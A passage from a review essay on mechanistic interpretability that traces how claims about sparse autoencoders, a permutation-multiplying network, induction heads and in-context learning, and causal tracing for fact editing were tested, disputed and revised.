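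Smith and colleagues tested whether autoencoders could help detect harmful requests, including requests disguised in ways absent from the training data. An ordinary probe on all the activations did almost perfectly. A probe on a single autoencoder feature could not fit even the training examples, and one on about 20 features fitted them but did distinctly worse on the newly disguised requests. The autoencoders did help to find flaws in the training data. The researchers said that the probing result alone would not have changed their minds. They also cited absorption and other teams' disappointing results, including *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, which found that adding autoencoders to a set of simpler methods brought no consistent gain.

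The researcher Sam Marks replied that the probing test did not justify such a strong conclusion. Even an autoencoder that split a model's activations perfectly into human concepts might not produce better probes, because a detector that relies on a few concepts need not generalise better than one that uses everything. If a simple classifier does better, this may show that the task didn't need interpretability, not that autoencoders are a bad interpretability method. Marks also argued that even a rough account of how a model works internally can be useful. In earlier work, he and his colleagues had used autoencoder features to stop a classifier from relying on gender when it guessed people's professions, without needing data that separated the two. He conceded that deleting gendered words had since proved effective on that task, and that people who had hoped for a complete and accurate account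 of a model's concepts should change their views substantially.

Much of the disagreement was therefore about which claim the evidence weakened. The results on absorption and dictionary size count strongly against the hope that autoencoders would reveal a model's true list of concepts, but much less against using them to suggest hypotheses, which Neel Nanda of the DeepMind team still considered their most promising use. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (December 2025), Nanda described the team's wider move away from complete reverse-engineering and towards methods it could test on practical safety problems.

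The DeepMind team shows little sign of anchoring. The paper on absorption appeared in September 2024, the random-network results in January 2025 and the paper on dictionary size in February, so the team changed direction about six months after the first paper. Nanda co-authored the dictionary-size paper with Lee Sharkey, who had helped introduce sparse autoencoders to language-model research, so people with a stake in the method were producing the evidence against it. If Marks was right about the probing test, the team risked reading too much into a new result.

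Critics have complained that the failure was predictable and that the field took far too long to notice it, partly because researchers ignored older work on explaining AI systems. The complaint has some merit. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites work from 2018 showing that saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an input that supposedly matter to a network, can look plausible even after the network's weights are randomised. Bolukbasi and colleagues had warned about top-activating examples in 2021. But Anthropic's 2023 control had favoured sparse autoencoders, and nobody could have known that it would fail in larger models until somebody ran it on them.

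Habits are changing, though more slowly than research priorities. *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry* (2026) used a sparse autoencoder to detect the traces that further training leaves in a model. Random directions worked just as well as the learned features, so the paper does not present its finding as evidence about autoencoder features. But in 2026, five years after the BERT paper, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen still described naming a feature from its top examples and checking it with one steering run as the standard procedure. Anchoring may explain this, but the effort of testing explains it at least as well. A language model can label a quarter of a million features automatically, whereas testing what each one does takes many more experiments, which a researcher who only needs somewhere to start looking may not think worthwhile.

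## Two explanations of one network that multiplies permutations

Even careful testing may not single out one explanation. Two teams studied the same small network, supported their accounts with ablations and other interventions, and reached different conclusions about how it works. The network should have been easy to explain, because mathematicians completely understand its task and researchers can check all 14,400 possible inputs. A third team later found that both accounts were partly right. Lan and colleagues open their proposal for auditing interpretability claims with this dispute.

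### Permutations, cosets and the network

A permutation is a way of rearranging items among a fixed number of places. Three items have six permutations, and five items have 120. Doing one permutation and then another has the same effect as some single permutation, which mathematicians call their product. For example, swapping the items in places 2 and 3, then the items in places 1 and 2, moves the item that began in place 1 to place 2, the one that began in place 2 to place 3, and the one that began in place 3 to place 1.

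A subgroup is a set of permutations whose products all stay within the set. With three items, "do nothing" and "swap places 2 and 3" form a subgroup, because they are the two permutations that keep the item in place 1 there. Combining every member of a subgroup with the same permutation gives a coset. If a swap of places 1 and 2 comes after each member, both results send the item in place 1 to place 2. If the swap comes before each member, both results send the item in place 2 to place 1. The cosets of this subgroup therefore sort permutations either by where the item in place 1 goes or by which item ends up in place 1.

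The network is trained to output the product of two permutations of five items. Its inputs are arbitrary labels, so they don't show which permutations are alike. Each of its 128 hidden neurons adds one learned number for the first permutation to another for the second, then applies a ReLU, a function that keeps positive totals and turns negative ones into 0. The output layer uses the results to score all 120 candidate answers. The network trains on 40% of the possible pairs. It first memorises these and only much later gets the other pairs right, a pattern called grokking.

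### The matrix account

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed that the network turns permutations into matrices, which are grids of numbers, and multiplies them. Mathematicians can assign a matrix to every permutation so that multiplying the matrices matches combining the permutations. They call such an assignment a representation. The "sign" representation gives 1 to a permutation made of an even number of swaps and −1 to one made of an odd number. The "standard" representation gives each permutation of five items a four-by-four matrix. Writing ρ(*a*) for the matrix of permutation *a*, the proposed method has three steps:

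1. Look up the matrices ρ(*a*) and ρ(*b*) for the two inputs.
2. Multiply them in the hidden layer to get ρ(*ab*), the matrix of the product.
3. Score each candidate answer *c* by the trace of ρ(*ab*)ρ(*c*⁻¹), where *c*⁻¹ is the permutation that undoes *c*, and the trace is the sum of the numbers on a matrix's main diagonal.

If *c* is the right answer, *c*⁻¹ exactly undoes *ab*, and the trace takes its largest possible value.

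The project began at a party, where Joe Benton and Sam Marks saw that representations might explain the network. The method generalised an explanation that Nanda, Chan and others had given for networks that add numbers and take the remainder. Chughtai and colleagues offered four kinds of evidence, mostly modelled on that earlier work. They measured the network's error by its loss, which is 0 when the network is completely confident in the right answer and about 4.8 when it guesses at random.

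- The output scores followed the predicted traces. Their correlation was 0.767 with the traces of the standard representation and 0.509 with those of the sign representation, and the two patterns together explained 84.8% of the variance in the scores.
- The weights on both inputs consisted almost entirely of numbers from the matrices of these two representations, as did about 94% of the output weights.
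- The activations of the hidden neurons contained the product. Seven neurons dealt with the sign representation, 119 with the standard one, and two never fired. A linear calculation recovered the matrix of the product from the activations almost exactly.
- Ablating the standard representation of the product in the hidden layer raised the loss from 0.00000238 to 7.55, which is worse than guessing. Ablating what the account treated as noise did no harm and often helped.

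Chughtai and colleagues then trained two types of network on each of seven groups, which are systems of operations that combine as permutations do. They did four runs of each type per group and concluded that all the networks used the matrix method.

The explanation was weakest at its middle step, the matrix multiplication. A hidden neuron adds two numbers and applies a ReLU, which is not an obvious way to multiply matrices. Chughtai and colleagues worked out how neurons could multiply one-by-one matrices, like those of the sign representation, but not the four-by-four matrices that the network mainly relied on.

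### The coset account

Stander, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, recreated the set-up for permutations of five and six items. They first tried to restate the matrix findings in a related mathematical language. After many dead ends, they noticed that one neuron gave nearly the same value to every permutation in the same coset. Almost every other neuron did this too, though not always for cosets of the same subgroup.

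As one of their examples shows, such a neuron could work by testing whether the product sends the item in place 1 to place 5.

| Place | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number added if the first permutation sends the item in place 1 here | 4 | 2 | 0 | −2 | −4 |
| Number added if the second permutation sends the item from here to place 5 | −4 | −2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |

Suppose the first permutation sends the item in place 1 to place 2, which adds 2 to the total. If the second permutation sends the item in place 2 to place 5, it adds −2 and the total is 0. The total is 0 only when the product takes the item from place 1 to place 5. If the second permutation instead sends the item in place 4 to place 5, the total is 4 and the neuron fires. But if it sends the item in place 1 to place 5, the total is −2, which the ReLU turns into 0.

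Of the 25 combinations in the table, five give 0, ten give a positive total and ten a negative one. When the neuron fires, the product must be outside the coset, so the output layer can lower the scores of the 24 permutations inside it. When the neuron doesn't fire, the product could be inside or outside. Another neuron with all the signs reversed can catch the ten cases this one misses. There are 25 ways to pair a starting place with a finishing place, and neurons covering all of them can identify any permutation of five items.

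To measure how closely a neuron follows the cosets of a subgroup *H*, Stander and colleagues took the number *f* that it adds for each permutation and calculated the coset concentration:

C_H(*f*) = (sum of the variances of *f* within each coset of *H*) ÷ (variance of *f* over all permutations)

The neuron in the table scores 0 because its number never varies within a coset. If cosets made no difference to a neuron, the variance within each of the five cosets would be about as large as the overall variance, and the score would be about 5. The group of permutations of five items has 156 subgroups, few enough to search for the one that fits each neuron best. More than 99.2% of the neurons scored below 1. Removing the other neurons left accuracy unchanged in 126 of 128 networks.

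Stander and colleagues also replaced the ReLU in the trained networks with an absolute value, which turns −2 into 2 instead of 0. If each neuron is half of an on/off switch, this change should complete the switch. The average loss fell from 1.97 × 10⁻⁶ to 3.69 × 10⁻¹³, a factor of about five million. The coset account predicts such an improvement, while the matrix account gives no obvious reason to expect it.

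### Why most of the evidence fitted both accounts

The two accounts describe different calculations but can predict the same output scores. In the standard representation, a permutation's trace is the number of items it leaves in place, minus one. A candidate's matrix score is therefore the number of items that it and the right answer send to the same place, minus one. The right answer scores 4, a candidate that agrees with it on three items scores 2, and one that agrees on none scores −1.

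Suppose the network has a perfect detector for each of the 25 pairs of places. Whenever the product is outside a detector's coset, the detector subtracts one point from every candidate inside it. Each candidate then loses a point for every item it sends to the wrong place. The right answer scores 0, agreement on three items gives −2, and agreement on none gives −5. These are the matrix scores minus 4, and subtracting the same amount from every candidate's score doesn't change the network's answer. Real neurons are less exact, but Stander and colleagues show more generally why counting shared cosets should produce scores that correlate with the traces.

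The weights fit both accounts for a similar reason. If a neuron responds only to where one item goes, and its five values average 0, then its weights are a combination of entries in the standard matrices. The neuron in the table meets both conditions.

Even recovering the product's matrix from the hidden layer doesn't show that the network multiplied matrices. The simplest matrix for a permutation of five items has 25 entries, each of which is 1 if the permutation moves the item in a particular starting place to a particular ending place and 0 if it doesn't. A full set of coset detectors would supply these entries, and the standard representation is a compressed version of the same matrix. Ablating this information would ruin performance however the network had obtained it.

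Stander and colleagues did not find the network multiplying matrices. They think the earlier team made this mistake because it had no mechanism for how the network would do the multiplication, so it could not test whether the hidden layer behaved as predicted.

Each team had nevertheless found something that the other's account did not explain. Weights can be combinations of matrix entries without being constant on cosets, so the matrix account gave no reason to expect cosets. The coset account did not explain why each neuron used only one representation. For example, some neurons were built on the subgroup of permutations that keep the items in places 1 to 3 within those three places. A function that picks out this subgroup normally draws on two representations, in proportions of about 56% and 44%, but each of these neurons used only one of the two. Stander and colleagues said they could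 not explain this.

### What both teams had missed

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, first checked whether the coset team's interventions could distinguish the two accounts. They in effect ran a null control by repeating the interventions on networks that add numbers and keep the remainder after dividing by 53. Because 53 is prime, the only subgroups are the whole group and the one containing only 0, so these networks could not be using the coset method.

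| Change to the trained network | Average loss, permutations of five items | Average loss, addition with remainder |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.00000197 | 0.0711 |
| Swap the weights for the two inputs | 4.76 | 4.15 |
| Reverse the sign of both inputs' weights | 0.00000197 | 0.0663 |
| Reverse the sign of the first input's weights only | 22.39 | 17.2 |
| Replace the ReLU with an absolute value | 3.69 × 10⁻¹³ | 0.0045 |
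| Add noise averaging +1 to the neurons' totals | 0.029 | 1.79 |
| Add noise averaging −1 to the neurons' totals | 0.0021 | 0.780 |

The second group of networks started with a higher loss, partly because Wu and colleagues trained them for less time, but each change had much the same effect in both groups. The improvement from the absolute value has a simple explanation that doesn't involve cosets. A ReLU of *x* equals half of *x* plus half of its absolute value. The half-of-*x* terms cancel out across the neurons, so replacing the ReLU with the absolute value roughly doubles the output scores. Doubling the scores of a network that already gives the right answers makes it more confident and lowers its loss.

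Stander and colleagues had said that these interventions made them confident that they understood the network. Different results could have counted against the coset account, but the actual results were weak evidence for it, no matter how far the loss fell.

Wu and colleagues then looked at which combinations of matrix entries each neuron used, and found a structure that both teams had overlooked. It is easiest to picture with four items. Each permutation of four items corresponds to a rotation or reflection of a tetrahedron, a pyramid with four triangular faces, that moves its four corners among themselves. Five items need five evenly spaced corners in four dimensions. The network picks a direction in this space, which gives every corner a height. In the neuron from the table, the heights are 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4. A typical set of neurons calculates the score for a candidate *z*, given inputs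 *x* and *y*, as:

score(*z*) = −Σ [**b** · ρ(*z*)**b′**] × ReLU[**b** · ρ(*x*)**a** − **a** · ρ(*y*)**b′**]

Here **a** is the chosen direction, **b** and **b′** are corners, and the sum runs over all 25 pairs of corners. The matrices only move corners to other corners, so the number inside the ReLU is always one corner's height minus another's. It is 0 when the two corners are the same.

The weights therefore come from representations, as the matrix team said, and are constant on cosets, as the coset team said. Wu and colleagues prove that a neuron's weights for one input have both properties exactly when they come from corners and a direction in this way. Neither team had described how the neurons fit together. The neurons in a set all share one direction and together cover every pair of corners, so a candidate's score depends only on how it differs from the right answer, and the network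 treats every pair of inputs alike.

This structure also explains an unexpected result in the first paper. Chughtai and colleagues had expected networks to show no preference between the standard representation and another that also uses four-by-four matrices, but the networks learned the standard one much more often. According to Wu and colleagues, the smallest suitable set of corners for the standard representation has five members and needs 25 neurons, while the smallest for the other has ten and needs 100. Across all the representations, the smaller this set, the more often the networks learned the representation.

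To test their account further, Wu and colleagues used it to prove minimum levels of accuracy for 100 trained networks. For each network, a program built an idealised version that followed the account exactly and calculated the margin by which the right answer outscored the best wrong one. It then calculated the most that the real network's scores could differ from the ideal ones. Where the margin was larger than this difference, the real network had to be right. The proof guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 of the 100 networks. It took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.20 seconds to try every input. A similar proof based on the coset account could not guarantee accuracy above 0% for any network, though Wu and colleagues caution that their translation of that account may have been too pessimistic.

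Their own account also gave a guarantee of about 0% for roughly half of the networks, even though they answered correctly. Many of these networks departed from the account, for example by using different directions in different neurons. The unexplained networks still had both properties that the earlier teams had reported. A researcher could therefore confirm either earlier finding in a network without knowing how it gets its answers.

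### Did anyone resist the better explanation?

The early evidence was far better than a handful of top-activating examples. Chughtai and colleagues examined all the weights, ran ablations and repeated the analysis on other groups. But they started with a theory and mostly tested its predictions, almost all of which would also hold if the network was detecting cosets. They needed a test for which the two explanations predicted different results, and such a test is hard to design before anyone has thought of the second explanation.

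Both teams claimed too much. Chughtai and colleagues wrote that all their networks implemented the matrix method, but had not shown how the hidden layer multiplied four-by-four matrices. Stander and colleagues criticised them for this gap, then claimed to have completely reverse-engineered the network. Their finding about cosets was new evidence that the matrix account had not predicted, but it didn't show that representations were irrelevant. Wu and colleagues provided the evidence that clarified how the two findings fit together, but not until 20 months after the first paper.

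There is little sign that anyone resisted the challenge to the matrix account. Stander and colleagues thank Chughtai for helpful discussions and report that Nanda urged them not to hold back for fear of offending. This doesn't prove that either Chughtai or Nanda gave up the matrix account, but people determined to protect a published claim would be unlikely to help its critics. Chughtai and colleagues had also reported that, contrary to their own prediction, the networks tended to learn the standard representation, which gave others a useful clue.

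The matrix account continued to attract support. *Replicating Toy Models of Universality* (Reed, July 2024), a course project, repeated the tests of the output scores and the input and output weights. Reed considered them sufficient to confirm the first paper's thesis. But Reed's networks added numbers and took the remainder after dividing by 113, which is also prime, so the coset account could not have applied to them and the tests had no bearing on the dispute over permutations. The project was a learning exercise with limited time, so it shouldn't be read as a refusal to accept better evidence.

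The delay seems to have come more from underdetermination than from anchoring. For most of those 20 months, each account had evidence for it and no decisive evidence against it. The underdetermination was less severe than in the tiny XOR networks, where many complete explanations fitted the behaviour perfectly. Here, a closer look at the weights showed how the two partial explanations fitted together, at least in about half of the networks.

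The matrix account may still have influenced what the later researchers looked for. Stander and colleagues spent the first half of their investigation working with representations, and a team unaware of the matrix account might have noticed the cosets sooner. But Stander and colleagues also used the mathematics of representations to work out where to start looking, and they thought the project would have been much harder, perhaps impossible, without it.

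## Induction heads as the explanation of in-context learning

A claim about induction heads, a kind of attention head found in almost every language model, spread much further than the dispute over permutations, which stayed within a few teams. In March 2022, researchers at Anthropic suggested, with heavy hedging, that these heads might explain most in-context learning in models of any size. Other researchers sometimes repeated the claim without the hedges. In 2025, experiments showed that a different kind of head matters more for what most people mean by in-context learning.

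### How a model completes a repeated pattern

In-context learning is a language model's ability to make better predictions by using what is in its prompt, with no change to its weights. Given "hot: cold, tall: short, early:", a good model will answer "late" without being told to produce opposites.

An induction head does something simpler, which is to continue a pattern that has already occurred. Suppose a novel has mentioned the Dursleys, and the model splits the name into the tokens "D", "urs" and "ley". When "urs" comes up again, two heads in different layers predict the rest of the name:

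1. In an earlier layer, a previous-token head has copied information about each token to the one after it. The first "ley" therefore carries a record that "urs" came before it.
2. At the second "urs", the induction head looks for a token with that record, finds "ley", and makes "ley" more likely as the next token.

These steps work for any pair of tokens, even random ones. Researchers therefore find induction heads by giving a model the same random sequence twice and checking which heads attend to the token that followed the current one the first time.

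### What the Anthropic team claimed

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, suggested that induction heads might do most of the in-context learning in large models. They had in mind a broad version of the mechanism, which could match similar words as well as identical ones. To measure in-context learning they compared the model's loss, or prediction error, at two positions in a text:

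in-context learning score = average loss at the 500th token − average loss at the 50th token

A model that uses its context well predicts the 500th token better than the 50th, so its score is further below zero. Olsson and colleagues knew that many researchers used "in-context learning" to mean few-shot learning, doing a task after seeing a few examples in the prompt. They chose the broader measure so that their results would not depend on which tasks they picked, and wrote that it was correlated with few-shot learning on average.

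Olsson and colleagues followed 34 models through training. In models with more than one layer, the gap between the loss at position 50 and the loss at position 500 grew abruptly early in training, from less than 0.15 to about 0.4, then stayed there. A gap of 0.4 means that the model typically gives the right token about 1.5 times as much probability at position 500 as at position 50. Induction heads formed in the same short period. One-layer models, in which no head can use another's output, formed no induction heads and improved little at in-context learning. When the researchers changed the architecture so that a head could match on the preceding token without using an earlier layer's output, one-layer models improved too, and deeper models improved sooner.

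The strongest evidence came from ablations in small models made only of attention layers, where removing the induction heads removed almost all in-context learning, as the team measured it. Ordinary language models also contain layers called MLPs, which process each token separately and make ablations harder to interpret. The team had no ablations for its full-scale models. For one with about 13 billion parameters, it gave examples of induction heads that also did something more abstract. One head matched words across English, French and German versions of a sentence. Another helped sort phrases such as "March fish" and "blue cherry" into four categories by attending mostly to earlier phrases in the same category.

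Olsson and colleagues graded their own evidence:

| Claim | Small models, attention layers only | Small models with MLPs | Large models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induction heads do some in-context learning | Strong, causal | Strong, causal | Medium, correlational and mechanistic |
| Induction heads do most of it | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Medium, correlational |

"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" calls its evidence for large models "preliminary and indirect" and describes how its hypothesis could be wrong. Models may learn to combine heads across layers during the early period of training when induction heads form, which would produce both induction heads and other useful mechanisms. In a large model, those other mechanisms might contribute more to in-context learning. The paper also warns that the mechanism could change later in training even if the in-context learning score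 stayed constant.

### Whether the heads work as described

The claim rests on a description of what induction heads do. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, tested that description in 2022. Any account of a mechanism implies that some of the network's activations don't matter. The method in *Causal Scrubbing* replaces those activations with ones from other inputs and checks whether the model still behaves the same.

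*Causal scrubbing results on induction heads* tests a simple two-step account of the induction heads in a two-layer model without MLPs, on tokens where induction was likely to help. Feeding unrelated text to the model's two induction heads raised its loss on these tokens from 0.160 to 0.213. A complete account of the heads should recover the whole difference of 0.053, but the two-step account recovered 35% of it.

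The simple account's claim that the head copies only the token it attends to recovered 90% on its own. Its claim about what the head searches for recovered only 51%. The heads matched on several recent tokens, not just the current one, and relied on first-layer heads besides the previous-token head. An account with these additions recovered 86% in the detailed results, although the introduction gives 89%.

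Redwood's researchers had asked some of the 2022 paper's authors to guess how much the simple account would recover. The guesses were roughly right, so they evidently did not think the simple account was complete. The test has little bearing on the paper's larger claim, though, because induction heads could do most in-context learning or very little of it, whether or not the simple account fully describes how they work.

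### Heads that carry the task

Copying alone can't explain why a model answers "late" in the list of opposites, because "late" does not appear in the prompt. Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, looked for heads that represent the task itself. They ran a model on many prompts for one task, such as giving opposites, and recorded each head's average output. They then shuffled the answers in the examples so the prompt no longer showed the task, replaced one head's output with its earlier average, and measured how much this raised the probability of the right answer.

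A few heads in the middle layers had large effects across many tasks. Todd and colleagues added together the average outputs of the strongest ones, ten in the six-billion-parameter model GPT-J, and called the sum a function vector. When GPT-J received a single word with no examples, its average accuracy on six tasks was 5.5%. Adding the function vector for each task raised it to 57.5%. In a Llama 2 model with 70 billion parameters, accuracy rose from 8.2% to 83.8%. These figures cover only questions that the model could answer after seeing ten correct examples. The vectors also worked in ordinary sentences. With the English-to-French vector, GPT-J completed "The word 'daily' means" with "tous les jours" instead of "every day".

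Some of these function vector heads attended to text much as induction heads do, but not all of them did so on other repeated text. Todd and colleagues did not claim to have fully explained in-context learning. By the end of 2023, two candidate mechanisms each had experimental support, but nobody had compared them directly.

### Removing one kind of head without the other

Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, made the comparison in 12 models with between 70 million and 7 billion parameters. They gave every attention head two scores. For the induction score, they showed the model 50 random tokens twice and measured how much attention the head paid, from each token in the second copy, to the token that came next in the first. For the function vector score they followed Todd and colleagues:

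function vector score = P(right answer, shuffled examples, head's output replaced) − P(right answer, shuffled examples)

Here P is the probability the model gives to the right answer, and the replacement is the head's average output on proper examples of the task.

Very few heads were in the top 2% for both induction and function vector scores. Seven of the 12 models had none, and in the others the overlap was between 5% and 15%. But in most models, the top function vector heads also had high induction scores, at around the 90th to 95th percentile. Removing the top 10% of heads by induction score would therefore probably remove many function vector heads too.

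To prevent this, Yin and Steinhardt kept every head in the top 2% for function vectors when they removed induction heads, and kept the top 2% for induction when they removed function vector heads. In a model with 1,024 heads, this protects about 20. They removed between 1% and 20% of the heads by replacing each one's output with its average, then tested the models on 19 few-shot tasks with ten examples per prompt.

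Without exclusion, removing either kind of head lowered accuracy, but removing function vector heads lowered it more. With exclusion, in models above one billion parameters, removing induction heads lowered accuracy about as little as removing random heads, while removing function vector heads still lowered it a great deal. This difference grew with model size. In the smallest model, the two kinds of head had similar effects.

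This comparison somewhat favours function vector heads. Their score measures how much a head helps with few-shot answers, so protecting the top scorers also protects the heads most likely to matter. The experiment also can't show how much of the effect of heads with both properties comes from induction. Still, if matching and copying earlier text were the main source of few-shot learning, removing many of the heads best at it should have done more damage than removing heads at random.

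### Why the two studies disagreed

Yin and Steinhardt give three reasons, and consider the difference in measures the most important. When they used the loss at the 50th and 500th tokens, as Olsson and colleagues had, the result was reversed. In models with more than 345 million parameters, removing induction heads did more damage than removing function vector heads, though the difference shrank as models grew. This makes sense, because the 500th token is often part of a name or phrase that has already occurred in the document. Olsson and colleagues were therefore right, on their own measure, that induction heads matter, but the comparison doesn't show whether these heads account for most in-context learning in large models.

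Another reason is that heads' induction scores and function vector scores are correlated. Earlier studies, including one by Joy Crosbie and Ekaterina Shutova, had removed induction heads and found that few-shot accuracy fell. These studies had not controlled for the correlation, so some of the drop they attributed to induction may have come from removing heads that also carried function vectors. The remaining reason is that the most detailed evidence for induction heads came from small models, where they matter about as much as function vector heads.

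### Heads that change during training

The two mechanisms also turned out to be connected. Yin and Steinhardt examined training checkpoints of seven Pythia models. Induction heads appeared around step 1,000 of 143,000, and function vector heads around step 16,000. Many of the heads with high function vector scores at the end of training had started with high induction scores, which then fell. None of the final induction heads had started as function vector heads. Few-shot accuracy began to rise at about the time the induction heads appeared and kept rising long afterwards.

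Yin and Steinhardt suspect that induction helps a model learn the more complex mechanism and then becomes less important. They also consider that these heads may perform several functions at once, and that their induction scores may fall only because their attention becomes more varied. They suggest testing the first idea by removing induction heads during training.

In a similar experiment, described in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025) trained a model with one billion parameters but ignored its errors on the 31.7% of training tokens that it could have predicted by induction. Training therefore did little to reward copying. After 5,000 steps, the model could correctly continue 13.3% of repeated random sequences, compared with 93.7% for a normally trained model and 93.5% for a control model whose errors were ignored on the same number of randomly chosen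 tokens.

Poor copying did little harm to few-shot learning. On 34 tasks designed to need more than copying, the model that copied poorly averaged 19.5%, compared with 20.6% for the normal model. The normal model got some answers by copying, because the right answer sometimes appeared among the examples. When Şahin and colleagues removed such examples, the normal model fell to 15.1% and the other model scored 22.1%. Function vector heads developed even though strong induction heads were rare, which is evidence against the idea that they need induction as an intermediate step. But the model that copied poorly still had some weak induction-like heads, and both models did poorly on many of the tasks. The main comparison used one training run of each kind, although supplementary runs gave similar results.

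The model that couldn't copy got worse at in-context learning during training, by the measure based on the 50th and 500th tokens. When Şahin and colleagues calculated this measure using only tokens that copying could not predict, the normal model no longer showed a sudden early improvement. That improvement was one of the main reasons for linking induction heads to in-context learning in 2022, and it seems to have mostly reflected the model learning to copy.

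Kapl, Maile and colleagues (2026), in *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*, repeated the test with exclusion on three models of roughly three billion parameters. In all three, removing function vector heads harmed few-shot learning more, while removing induction heads did more harm by the token-loss measure, as Yin and Steinhardt had found. One model had an ordinary design. Kapl and colleagues had "grown" another by duplicating its layers during training, and the third was "looped", meaning it ran some of its layers twice. The grown and looped models relied more on induction heads for few-shot learning than the ordinary one did. The importance of induction heads may therefore depend on how developers build a model as well as on its size.

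### How other researchers cited the claim

Induction heads are still a standard example in mechanistic interpretability. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026), a long survey, uses them as a case study in three separate chapters. The citations in this section show several ways the claim changed, but they are too few to show how often researchers dropped the original hedges.

*Large Language Model Safety* (2024), another survey, kept part of the uncertainty by describing induction heads as "believed to be critical" for in-context learning. *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning* (2025) cited Olsson and colleagues as having shown that ablating these heads "wipes out most in-context learning". This was true of their small attention-only models, a restriction the citation omits. *In-Context Learning in Speech Language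 Models* (Pouw, Mohebbi and colleagues, 2026) said that the 2022 paper had argued that induction heads are "the primary mechanism", and that Crosbie and Shutova had later corroborated this.

Pouw and colleagues found that ablating the top induction heads in a speech model eliminated its ability to learn from examples how to read a sentence aloud. This is new evidence that heads with high induction scores matter, but some of the ablated heads may also carry function vectors. Reading aloud also requires a model to reproduce the words in its prompt, so copying may help more with this task than with giving opposites or translating.

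Some papers make more cautious claims. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports only that the heads emerge at the same time as a sharp increase in in-context learning. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) describes removing the single strongest induction head from small models and testing how well they complete copied text. The effect was clear in three models but weak or absent in the GPT-2 family, and the paper concludes only that induction circuits play a causal role.

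*The AI Side of the Human-AI Companion Relationship* (2026) correctly says that the ablations were in smaller models, but then treats the result as confirming that when an AI companion seems to adapt to its user over a conversation, this is an identifiable and limited computation. The ablations could not confirm that for the much larger models that companion apps are likely to use.

The correction has also lost detail when cited. *Position* (Biderman, Khan and colleagues, 2026) calls the study of induction heads a success story and says later work has "deepened and complicated" the link between these heads and in-context learning. It cites Yin and Steinhardt for the claim that models rely less on induction heads as they memorise each task in their weights, but Yin and Steinhardt did not test memorisation. Yin and Steinhardt themselves described the 2022 evidence as coming from attention-only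 models with one to three layers, although Olsson and colleagues had also studied much larger models. They also cited the 2022 paper for the view that induction heads are the key to few-shot learning, although Olsson and colleagues had not defined in-context learning as few-shot learning.

### Did the early claim slow anyone down?

The evidence in 2022 was good for small models and mostly circumstantial for large ones. Olsson and colleagues stated their conclusion accordingly, and if they were wrong, it was about a possibility they had called unproven. They had also raised, in general terms, the possibilities that other heads contribute more in large models and that the mechanism changes later in training, both of which Yin and Steinhardt later found.

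For most of the three-year delay, until 2025, nobody had run an experiment that could separate the roles of induction heads and function vector heads in few-shot learning. The discovery of function vectors had offered a rival explanation without testing it against induction heads, and the ablations by Crosbie and Shutova seemed to support induction heads. A researcher who believed in 2024 that induction heads drive few-shot learning was therefore following the published evidence.

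Some researchers adopted the revision quickly. Şahin and colleagues built on it within the year, and *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up* (2026) draws on Yin and Steinhardt's procedure for finding function vector heads. There is no sign that the original team resisted the revision. Neel Nanda, one of the 2022 paper's core contributors, gave Yin and Steinhardt feedback on their draft. He had earlier encouraged the critics of his own work on permutations.

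The best candidate for anchoring is that induction heads were still being described as the primary mechanism in 2026, but a sentence summarizing earlier work is poor evidence of what its authors believe. They may not have known about the newer result, or may have meant the other kind of in-context learning. The double meaning probably caused more confusion than loyalty to the first explanation did. Because both abilities had the same name, researchers treated evidence about predicting the 500th token as evidence about learning from examples.

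Dropping hedges can also make readers overconfident without any anchoring. Someone who first reads that induction heads are "the primary mechanism" of in-context learning starts with a stronger claim than the original team ever published. They may therefore need more evidence to change their mind than the team did, even if they weigh every later experiment correctly.

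## Where a model stores facts, and how it represents an Othello board

Researchers corrected two claims from 2022 about eleven months after each was published. One claim was about where a language model stores facts, and the other was about how a small model represents the board in the game Othello. People who study the Othello model adopted the correction almost immediately, but some people who edit facts in language models still choose where to edit using reasoning that failed a test in January 2023.

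### Tracing a fact through a model

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, asked where a model finds "Seattle" when it completes "The Space Needle is in downtown". Their method, causal tracing, is a form of activation patching with three runs:

1. Run the model on the sentence and save its internal states.
2. Run it again with random noise added to the tokens of "Space Needle", so that it loses track of the subject and will probably answer wrongly.
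3. Repeat the noisy run, but restore one saved state, at one token and one layer, and see how far the right answer recovers.

tracing effect = P(Seattle, noisy subject, one state restored) − P(Seattle, noisy subject)

The noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points across 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters. Restoring a single state in layer 15 of 48, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 points. Most of this seemed to come from the MLP layers, since restoring their output recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention. Meng and colleagues hypothesised that MLPs in the middle layers retrieve stored facts about a subject when the model processes the end of the subject's name.

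They tested this by editing the model. Their method, ROME, treats the weights of an MLP layer as a lookup table in which a pattern representing the subject retrieves the subject's properties. It changes one layer's weights so that the pattern for the Space Needle retrieves "Paris" instead. Edited models almost always gave the new answer a higher probability than the old one, and did so for 96.4% of reworded prompts. Edits carried over to new wordings best when made in the middle layers, with a peak at the 18th, near the layers that tracing had identified. Meng and colleagues took this as a sign that they understood both where the model stores facts and how. The default layers for ROME and its successor MEMIT, which can edit many facts at once, came from average tracing results.

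### Whether the traced layer is the one to edit

The average tracing effect and the average editing success can peak at the same layer without one explaining the other. Suppose tracing places one fact in layer 6 and another in layer 18. If an edit works by changing a fact where the model stores it, editing layer 6 should work better on the first fact than on the second. We can't test that prediction with averages over many facts.

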